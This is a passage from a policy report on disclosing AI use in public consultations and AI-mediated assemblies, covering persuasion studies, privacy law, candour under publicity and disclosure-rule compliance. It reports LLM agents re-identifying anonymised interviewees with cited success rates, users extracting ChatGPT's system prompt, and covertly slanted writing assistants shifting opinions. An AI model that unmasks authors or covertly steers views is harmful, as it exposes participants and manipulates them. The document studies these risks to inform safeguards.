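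The researchers showed workshop participants three possible labels for letters. "Crafted using AI technology" did badly. Participants preferred the one stating that the department had used AI to improve efficiency and that the letter had been "fully checked by a human". Some participants thought that any label might undermine trust in a correct answer.

The popular disclosure label worked largely because of the human involvement it described, so that description has to be true. The label would be hard to justify on a consultation report from CAT, since the department later made it optional to formally review the labels CAT assigns. Some workshop participants had worried that officials would grow complacent and stop checking properly.

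In its 2025 evaluation of CAT, the Department for Transport cites the workshops as evidence that the public is receptive, and hopes that publishing the evaluation will foster trust. A footnote mentions a national survey in which only 30% of adults agreed that they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. The two results measure different things because the workshop participants had seen a demonstration of ChatGPT, heard the department's safeguards explained, and had an evening to discuss them. Almost nobody who fills in a consultation form gets that preparation.

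### Labels and persuasion

A participant may trust a text less and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about who wrote it.

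The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 94.6% of the AI-label group believed the label, it made no detectable difference to persuasion. Its estimated effect compared with no label was 0.11 points (margin of error −1.73 to 1.96), so it can have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasion. Among older people, the AI label reduced persuasion by about three points compared with the human label.

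The study used policies on which few people had firm views, and "expert AI model" is a flattering description. A plainer label on a contested issue might have a larger effect. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results from other experiments. In one, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another, the label made the source seem less competent but didn't change people's intention to follow its advice.

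### Warnings about bias

Telling people that a tool is biased gives them more information than a label does, but it may not protect them either. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant had a hidden slant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the slant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

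*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, and their views moved towards the assistant's. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most people didn't notice the bias. The researchers tried warning participants about it beforehand and telling them afterwards, but co-author Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

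DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, that a warning of political bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a popular belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points when participants were first told that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and were shown OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

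A general message that models have biases, which AI companies try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more. That may explain why a warning helped here but not with the writing assistant, since it is easier to argue in a conversation than with a suggestion that finishes your own sentence.

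An AI mediator falls between the two. Participants can't interrupt while the draft is being written, but in systems like the Habermas Machine they critique it afterward. If a specific warning works mainly by making people argue, participants should see it before they read the draft, and they need a critique round afterward.

### Knowing the prompt after reading the draft

Suppose a participant sees the prompt only after the vote. It told the model to put "practical considerations" first, and the draft she endorsed opened with the cost of the scheme. She now knows roughly which way the draft leaned, but not how far, so she can't tell how much to correct for it. She may also be unable to think of the points a different prompt would have produced.

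Evidence from shopping suggests that late information changes few decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people who had chosen a book could keep it or take a cash bonus, and they made that choice both before and after the researchers debriefed them. After the debriefing, the share who kept the book fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment. Choosing a book is very different from endorsing a policy, and some people may have kept their book because they liked it.

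Participants could guard against the draft's framing by writing down their own view first, as the Habermas Machine requires. They could also read the draft next to one or two discarded drafts that frame the issue differently. That would show them what the draft leaves out while they can still object, which reading the prompt alone doesn't do. None of these experiments tested this.

### Who opens the notice

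The experiments usually show participants a notice they can't miss, but published prompts and logs tend to be behind a link. Older research on terms and conditions suggests that few people open such links. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a made-up social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed the alarming clauses in the terms of service, one of which demanded their first-born child as payment.

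People read short explanations when paid to. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that after its writing-assistant experiment, the researchers sent participants a plain-language account of what they had done and offered a 50-cent bonus for reading it. The 1,469 people who read it took a median of 109 seconds, enough time for about 430 words at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute.

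None of these studies counted how many participants in a consultation or assembly opened a notice about AI, or tested whether they understood it. If participants behaved like the software shoppers, 50 to 100 people would read the notice in a consultation with 50,000 respondents, and probably nobody would in an assembly of 100. Fifty readers may be enough to deter an operator, but an assembly that wants its members to know about the prompt has to give them time to read about it during the session. Two minutes of reading would take about an eighth of a fifteen-minute round.

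Participants may lack the knowledge to understand disclosures as well as the time to read them. Before the transport workshops, none of the 64 people who answered a question about AI felt they understood it very well, so they are unlikely to have got much from a temperature setting or a model identifier.

A notice can also leave out the changes people mind most. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports which changes 1,501 writers would accept from an AI writing assistant. They were most willing to seem clearer and more relevant, and least willing to seem more extreme in their politics or less open to changing their minds. A notice that says "we used AI to make your comments clearer" would therefore mention only one of the changes they minded least.

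### When lower trust is the right response

A fall in trust after disclosure is arguably a benefit, though much of this research treats it as a drawback. If a tool misses a quarter of the themes that people find, as CAT did in its blind test, someone who trusted it completely and now trusts it somewhat less has a more accurate view of it. On this view, an operator who judges disclosure by how much trust it produces has the wrong goal and may end up choosing the most reassuring label.

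In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people AI recommendations, some of them wrong, on medical cases. People were less likely to follow the wrong recommendations when the tool was described by its risk of error rather than its accuracy. "92% accurate" and "wrong 8% of the time" are equally honest and carry the same information, but publishing the second may protect participants better.

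Trust can also fall for bad reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT's sources leaned Republican and told Republicans that they leaned Democratic. The two claims can't both be right, but warnings like these made people in both parties harder to persuade, even though ChatGPT was defending the view most economists hold. Similarly, campaigners who dislike an assembly's conclusion could use an ordinary line in the published prompt to persuade people that the whole process was rigged.

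What people do with their doubts also matters. A participant who trusts the draft less may read it more carefully or write a sharper critique, which helps the group. But if she declines the invitation, the assembly loses one of the people most likely to spot a problem.

### Testing prompts and discarded drafts

The table shows how little of this evidence concerns the records that proposals for AI mediators usually ask operators to publish.

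| What people learn | Closest experiment | In deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| That AI was involved | Labels on messages; admissions by professors, firms and designers | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, with imagined sessions |
| How it was configured | News articles with more or less detail about AI use; warnings of bias | None of these studies |
| What it discarded | None of these studies | None of these studies |

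*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail news readers got about the use of AI in writing an article. Some disclosures lowered trust and others didn't, and the paper describes a trade-off between readers' trust and their wish for more transparency. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a survey in which 94% of news readers wanted to know when journalists use AI. But news readers can't object to the AI's configuration or ask for another draft, as an assembly member might.

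Zaghouani leaves open whether showing people the provenance of each clause increases or erodes their trust, and proposes an experiment with five groups of 150 people. One group would have a human facilitator and another an ordinary AI mediator. The other three would use Zaghouani's system, either complete, without the provenance display, or without the means to challenge a clause. Comparing the complete system with the version that lacks the display would isolate the effect of showing provenance. The experiment would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000.

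The groups are probably too small to detect a modest effect on trust. At the usual thresholds for significance and power, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. With 150 people per group, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 or larger. Detecting the AI penalty on perceived quality, which was 0.22, would take more than 300 people per group, and detecting the penalty on willingness to take part would take nearly 700. Because people who deliberate together influence one another, the experiment would need even more participants.

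A better test would vary the mediator as well as the disclosure. Half the tables would get drafts from a fair prompt and half from a slanted one. Within each half, some tables would learn only that AI was involved, some would also get a plain account of the prompt, and some would see two discarded drafts as well. If disclosure works, trust should fall at the tables with the slanted prompt but not at the others. Researchers could also ask participants to name a consideration the statement left out, to see whether they had noticed the gap or only become more suspicious. Since debriefing may not undo a shift in views, the tables should discuss an invented town's bus routes rather than a live political question.

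## What full logs cost: privacy, candour and manipulation

A reviewer who wants to trace a phrase to its source, or to compare the published prompt with alternatives, needs the participants' own words. Those words are political opinions, and the people who wrote them may have assumed that only a machine would read them. Replacing names with numbers before publishing the log protects participants only if nobody can identify them from their writing, and language models have made such identification much cheaper.

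### Identifying people from what they write

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that language models could guess Reddit users' location, income and sex from their posts. Their first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work. Anonymising the posts first didn't prevent this.

Those models inferred traits, but by early 2026, AI agents that search the web could often identify the person by name. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with the participants' consent and some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes matching scientists' accounts of their projects to published papers, using an ordinary agent and a few prompts in plain English. The paper also criticises the consent wording for stressing the benefits of the research and playing down this risk. *Large-scale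 online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack recovered 6 names from 24 interviews, and that the team's own agent correctly named 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong.

Lermen and colleagues ran a firmer test on 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to the agent. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person.

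Most participants in a public deliberation should be harder to identify than scientists, who publish under their own names, or people who openly link their accounts. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews, most of them with the general workforce, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They couldn't tell how many more people a better search would have found, so they also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web. With six of the set-ups, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence guesses were correct, so an attacker can discard most wrong guesses without checking them. All of these people had public web pages, so the rates are probably near the upper end for ordinary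 residents.

Deleting names, places and employers gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked them in a sample of interviews that at least one model had identified, and at least one model could still identify 85.3%. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had traced to one person or a handful. After Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, cleaned them, the three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of them.

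Li and colleagues' own method reduced this to between 0 and 7. An agent with web search first looks for details that could identify the person, such as an unusual project. A model then replaces only those passages, and the system picks the version that reveals least. By the paper's measure, the rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want.

Opinions rewritten for publication show the public roughly what people said, but they are not the text the AI mediator read. Re-running the model on them is a different experiment, and the rewriting may have removed the detail that led the model to its framing.

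### A hundred names on a website

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote about 65 words per question, while one of Wen and Li's interviews contains about 800 words from the interviewee. An attacker trying to identify who wrote a single opinion therefore has much less text to use. But if an assembly has published the names of its 100 members, the attacker has only 100 people to choose from. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, their method found 55% of the right accounts among 89,000 candidates and 68% among 1,000. In both cases, nine in ten of its answers were correct. Extending that trend to 100 candidates gives about 75%, though each account contained everything a user had posted on the site rather than a single opinion.

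*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) uses the common threshold that a record should be indistinguishable from at least four others. Assembly records easily fall short of this because organisers deliberately spread members across the population. Two sexes, five age bands and five regions make 50 combinations, so an assembly of 100 has about two members in each. If an opinion shows that its author is a woman in her sixties from the north, those details alone narrow the candidates to about two.

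*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still describes a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane, and proposes measuring the risk of identification by how many people an attacker can't rule out. An operator has the membership list, so it can count them for every opinion before release. Zaghouani's proposed log, which records each contributor's role, would make the counts smaller. In Wen and Li's interviews, nearly half of the personal details came up in the first answer, where people introduced themselves, so a mediator that asks only for an opinion would collect fewer of them.

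Fellow members can identify one another's texts even more easily. In a group of five, a member who recognises her own text has only four other texts to match to four people. Unanimous votes reveal positions without any matching, because anyone who knows who was in the group knows how each member voted. In one set of Habermas Machine groups, 38.6% ended up unanimous.

### Political opinions under European law

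The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts data revealing political opinions in a special category, along with data on health and religion. Article 9 forbids organisations to process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, a law based on substantial public interest, or archiving and research with safeguards. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU.

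These rules still apply to a log whose names have been replaced with numbers if someone could identify the authors by means they are reasonably likely to use. Under the preamble to the regulation, organisations should consider the cost and time identification would take and the technology available. When a search costs $1 to $4, it is hard to call identification unlikely, so a log that would have counted as anonymous in 2020 may not now.

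In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a consultation similar to those in this field. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked a bank's shareholders and creditors for comments, replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that comments expressing someone's opinion are data about that person. It also held that coded comments aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify who wrote them. An operator may therefore find it easier to give a coded log to one reviewer who can't identify anyone than to publish it.

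Participants who withdraw their consent can generally have their data erased under Article 17 of the GDPR, unless the operator has another legal ground for keeping it or deletion would seriously impair archiving or research in the public interest. An operator who has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold it, but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

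Erasure conflicts with an append-only log, where a deletion looks like tampering. To avoid this, the operator can store each opinion outside the log with a long random string, and log only a fingerprint of the two combined. If a participant withdraws, the operator deletes the opinion and the string. The chain of fingerprints stays intact, and nobody can recover the opinion from it.

This preserves the log, but after a withdrawal a reviewer can no longer re-run the model on its original input. If one person in a thousand withdraws, a consultation with 600 comments has a 45% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.999^600). The drafts may also still contain traces of what the person wrote. An operator can avoid most of the damage by having an outside reviewer re-run the setup within a week of the session and sign a report of the result. The report can be kept after the opinions are deleted because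 it doesn't contain any of them.

### What an audience does to an argument

Logs can also change what people say. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the Constitutional Convention of 1787 in Philadelphia, which met in secret, with the French Constituent Assembly of the same period, which debated in front of a public gallery. Speakers with an audience have to present their demands as good for everyone. Elster argued that this can civilise a debate even when it is hypocritical, because someone who has appealed to fairness in public can't easily demand something plainly unfair. But an audience also rewards grandstanding and makes it embarrassing to back down, so the delegates in Philadelphia found it easier to change their minds.

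Simone Chambers warns in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that people deliberating in secret can rely on selfish reasons they would be ashamed to give in public. But she also warns that before a large audience they slip into shallow appeals that aim to please, which she calls plebiscitary reason.

Participants write to an AI mediator privately. If they know that the operator will publish their opinions and critiques, they may write only what they would have said in front of the group.

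### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Staff had taped meetings of its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later extended this to future meetings. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

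*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses transcripts from before and after the discovery to test whether publicity makes members reluctant to disagree. According to later authors, it found that members became less likely to voice dissent from the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software to count and classify what members said from 1989 to 1997. The table shows how the part of the meeting where members argue about policy changed after November 1993.

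| | All members | Newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

The discussion became a series of longer, more scripted speeches. The first column needs caution because the economy changed over those years and staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions. The second column is more reliable because it compares people at the same meetings. Newcomers, who had the most to gain from building a reputation, pulled back most from the back-and-forth. They also became less likely to dissent from Greenspan's proposal and covered a narrower range of topics.

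Publicity also had a good effect. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members report on the economy, newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics, probably because they had prepared more. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, then took up more of the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

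Assembly members are strangers whose careers don't depend on the session, so they have less reason than central bankers to conform or to show off their preparation. But they may be more afraid of their neighbours or employer than a central banker is. The Federal Reserve result may apply better to officials who run a mediator. If they have to publish every prompt they try, they will probably prepare more carefully, but they may also stop trying odd ideas, or discuss them by phone instead. Greenspan feared this kind of evasion, in which the honest conversation moves to a meeting before the official one. Participants could do the same in a group chat and then submit opinions they had already agreed on, so even a complete log would miss the deliberation.

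### A laboratory test with coloured balls

Field data can't show why people behave as they do, so Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested 132 students in Zurich. Two voters had to work out whether a jar was blue or red. Each saw one ball. For a quarter of voters, on average, the ball always matched the jar's colour, and for the others it matched 55% of the time. The voters could compare notes and chat before voting, and the group's answer was blue unless both voted red. An observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Voters' pay depended on that estimate, so they had a reason to look clever.

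| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's answer | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Individual votes as well | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

With everything public, poorly informed voters tended to stick to the colour they had first named, since changing it would have revealed how little they knew. Of those who told their partner in the chat how well informed they were, 80% claimed to be well informed. Pairs therefore rarely agreed on red, which hurt them when red was right and helped them when blue was. The overall gap between 27.0% and 33.3% could easily be due to chance, but the effects for each colour are clear. Publicity may protect an existing arrangement when a group must agree unanimously to change it.

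The middle row is the most relevant to a deliberation log. Publishing only the votes produced results close to those under full publicity, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to do no harm. In the private discussion, 19% of well-informed voters misled their partner about the ball, apparently to look better by comparison. An operator that publishes each member's votes under a recognisable label may therefore damage the discussion even if it keeps every opinion secret.

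In both studies, the observers knew who had spoken or voted. If nobody could connect a log entry to a person, participants would have little reason to protect their reputations, so an operator who reduces the risk of identification should also get more candid opinions. But participants have to believe the risk is low, and a promise of anonymity is less convincing now that newspapers can report how easily agents identify people.

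### Writing for the prompt

Publishing the prompt creates a different problem, because participants can write to suit it. If the prompt includes an instruction to mention points that several people raise, a campaign group can ask its supporters to raise the same point in different words, and if personal experience is to be valued, the group can supply anecdotes. This is why Bicakci would hide scoring instructions from grant applicants.

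People can exploit an operator's rules more precisely when those rules are more exact. Zaghouani's proposal sorts opinions into clusters, rewards drafts that cover all of them, and allows clusters to count equally whatever their size. Suppose there are five equally weighted clusters and a campaign fills one, giving it a fifth of the weight. If its supporters split up and make three distinct arguments, they fill three of seven clusters, or 43%. Zaghouani also limits each participant to three objections per round but allows up to two more for people from under-represented clusters, which gives participants a reason to pose as a small minority. Zaghouani lists such manipulation as a risk and includes tests for it, but doesn't measure how often it would work.

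If the prompt is kept secret, only the people who know it can exploit it. Officials, contractors and the organisations they talk to may learn what it contains, while someone filling in the form at home won't. Users extracted ChatGPT's system prompt without permission, so a determined campaign could probably extract a council's. Publishing the prompt gives everyone the same information, although groups with paid staff will still make better use of it.

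Careful timing removes much of the conflict between publishing the prompt and preventing manipulation. The operator can seal the prompt before submissions open, publish it once they close, and only then ask people to endorse a statement. This prevents outsiders from tailoring submissions to the prompt and still lets participants object to it before they vote. People who know the prompt before it is published could still exploit it, so the operator should list them and bar them from contributing. The operator should also test the prompt beforehand by adding 30 invented submissions from a coordinated campaign to a set of ordinary ones and measuring how much the summary changes.

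Choosing members by lot limits the problem further, because a campaign can't enrol its supporters in an assembly. It can still lobby the members if it knows who they are, which is a reason to publish their names only after the final vote.

### Releasing less, later or to fewer people

Organisers can publish the system prompt, model snapshot, sampling settings and voting rule without compromising privacy, because none of them contains anything a participant wrote. The drafts are usually safe to publish too, once someone has checked them for identifying details. Opinions, critiques and individual votes are harder to publish safely, and each way of protecting them limits what reviewers can check.

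| Remedy | What it protects | Which check it weakens or destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Participants from pressure at the time | Re-running a closed model, which may have gone |
| Participants edit their own text | People who said something they regret | Re-running the setup on the text the model read |
| Tiered consent, where each person chooses who sees their text | People with most to lose | Comparing a summary with the whole range of opinion |
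| Differential privacy | Everyone, with a mathematical guarantee | Tracing a phrase to its source |
| Access for sworn reviewers only | Everyone, if the reviewers keep their word | Checks by anybody else |

Delaying publication protects candour less than it seems to. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve became more cautious even though their transcripts would stay unpublished for five years. Delay also works badly with closed models, because many are shut down 12 to 16 months after release and may be gone by the time the logs come out. It may not protect identity either, since Wen and Li point out that data that look anonymous on release can become identifiable as more information about people accumulates.

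Editing has a precedent in Taiwan, where Audrey Tang, as digital minister, published transcripts of her meetings after giving participants ten working days to correct their remarks. This let people change their words but not delete the meeting. The operator of an AI mediator would also have to keep the unedited text, because that was the model's input. Otherwise, someone who disliked the outcome could soften or sharpen an opinion afterwards and make a fair summary look wrong. Publishing the number of people who edited their text, along with fingerprints of the originals, would at least help readers judge how far to trust the public version.

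**Tiered consent** lets each participant choose whether to publish their text, show it only to reviewers, or keep it from both the public and reviewers. But that choice probably depends on the participant's opinion. Suppose 20 of an assembly's 100 members hold an unpopular view, and half of them keep their text out of the public log, while only 8 of the other 80 do. The log then contains 82 opinions, of which 10, or 12%, express the unpopular view. A summary that fairly gives that view a fifth of the space will look biased towards it to anyone who checks the summary against the log.

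**Differential privacy** limits how much any one person can affect what the operator publishes. For every possible result, the method guarantees that

P(result | everyone's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result | the same data without one person)

and the reverse, where a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. The usual technique adds random noise to counts. If each person can mention up to five themes and *ε* is 1, the noise on each theme's count has a standard deviation of about 7. In a consultation with 50,000 responses nobody would notice, but in an assembly of 100 it could turn 34 people into 27 or 41.

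Differential privacy works much less well for running text. Differentially private rewriting typically replaces words at random, and Li and colleagues say strong noise often makes long interviews incoherent. They tested one such method with *ε* from 10 to 140 for each token. Even at 10, the strongest protection they tried, the guarantee is loose, since e^10 is about 22,000.

**Sworn reviewers** can do nearly every check, because they can read the original opinions, trace phrases and re-run the setup. The public then has to trust them, so the operator shouldn't be the only one choosing them. Each side of the issue could nominate one, and the reviewers could publish their disagreements as well as their findings. To avoid sending the opinions to another company, they would need a model that runs on their own machines or an agreement with the provider.

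Reviewers should also keep any AI agents they use off the web. Privacy instructions reduced the share of interviewees that Wen and Li's agents named from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. A reviewer's agent could likewise identify a participant while checking where a phrase came from, and the search company would then have a record of the participant's details.

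## When disclosure becomes a formality: evidence from disclosure rules

A law could require any of these arrangements, or a council could promise them on its website. Governments have already required or encouraged similar disclosure for other algorithms. Some of those rules are old enough that researchers have counted who complied and tried to find out who benefits.

### New York's hiring audits

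New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best-studied example. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The audit's main result is an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one sex or ethnic group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

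For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 trained students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace a human decision or "substantially assist" it, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have put the report where it is hard to find. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call null compliance. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

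The operator of an AI mediator could make the same argument. If a facilitator edits the model's draft, the council could say that a person wrote the statement and the model only helped. A disclosure rule for deliberation therefore needs a simpler trigger, such as any use of a language model on participants' words.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer's lawyers may well prefer not to publish.

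For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The city had no public collection of the audits, and some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on some applicants' sex or ethnicity, which can hide a low ratio. In the example above, if the tool had also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the women's true rate would be 40 of 120 and their ratio 0.67.

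The city's enforcement depends mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined it up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Outside researchers had already identified these companies as having published an audit, so the review couldn't find any that had published nothing.

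The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to research why so few people complain. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence is hard to find because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

### Registers that depend on self-reporting

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which DSIT published its record for Consult, began in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme. In February 2024 the government announced that departments would have to use it, and the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. The government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, so the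 voluntary years had produced about six. *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 in spring 2026. The highest count comes from Tesseract Academy, which collected 136 records by 73 public bodies from the government's website.

Making disclosure mandatory clearly produced more records. The government also met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. But the departments identified the tools themselves, the target excluded their associated public bodies, and a count of 136 can't show how many tools are missing. New York City has the same problem because it relies on agencies to declare the tools they use, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports. The city replied that its latest annual report listed more tools than any earlier one, which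 could mean better reporting or more tools in use.

The UK rule covers tools that government uses in decision-making or that interact with the public, so it would probably include an AI mediator a department runs. For public bodies outside central government, publication is only recommended, according to a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. A town council could therefore run an AI-assisted assembly without publishing a record.

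A published record can also be wrong or out of date, as Consult's was. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the service analysed published records in March 2026 to learn how well they increase public understanding and trust. Reading the records can show whether they are clear, but finding out whether they affect trust requires studying their readers, if they have any.

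Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public AI registers in September 2020. Their entries explain in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and how people oversee it, and readers can send feedback. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers that year as something other governments could learn from. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers covered only a limited number of systems and risked becoming "ethics theater", because they make a city's use of AI look normal and leave out the political argument about whether to use it. Their criticism applies most to timing, since an entry usually describes a system the city has already chosen. Feedback may improve that system but is unlikely to stop it.

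### Companies asked to explain themselves

An operator can pass on only what the model's maker discloses, and makers may be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they name their main data sources. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies. But some companies did withdraw information, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

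IBM scored 95. xAI, which had started publishing Grok's system prompts that year, scored 14 and shared last place with Midjourney. So a company can publish its prompts and still disclose very little about the rest of its system. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. An operator who builds an AI mediator on one of these models can't explain a slant that came from the model's training, no matter how much of its own work the operator publishes.

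The index is a good example of what a persistent reader can achieve. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to write their own transparency reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, companies that wrote such reports scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to gather the information. Companies with something good to report were probably more willing to write one, so the request probably does not explain the whole difference.

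### Records obtained on request

In January 2025, New Scientist asked for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. His department, DSIT, refused, according to its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) explains that the history would have included personal as well as official conversations. A second request covered only what Kyle had asked as a minister, and the department released those prompts and answers on 11 March, according to DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

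A record released on request has at least one interested reader. After the department released Kyle's ChatGPT records, Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, called one of the minister's questions "poorly considered", which is the kind of outside criticism that disclosure is meant to allow. But the two requests took 56 days in all because the department used the full 20 working days the law allows for each, and an assembly that meets over four weekends could have voted by then.

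Requests also fail when nobody kept the record, because an operator that never saves its drafts can truthfully reply that it has nothing to release. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) recounts that thousands of UK civil servants used Redbox, an in-house chatbot, but government departments told New Scientist that they don't retain the prompts. Guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that prompts and outputs produced for work are open to requests if the authority holds them. It advises authorities to move official material out of the AI tool and into their own records system.

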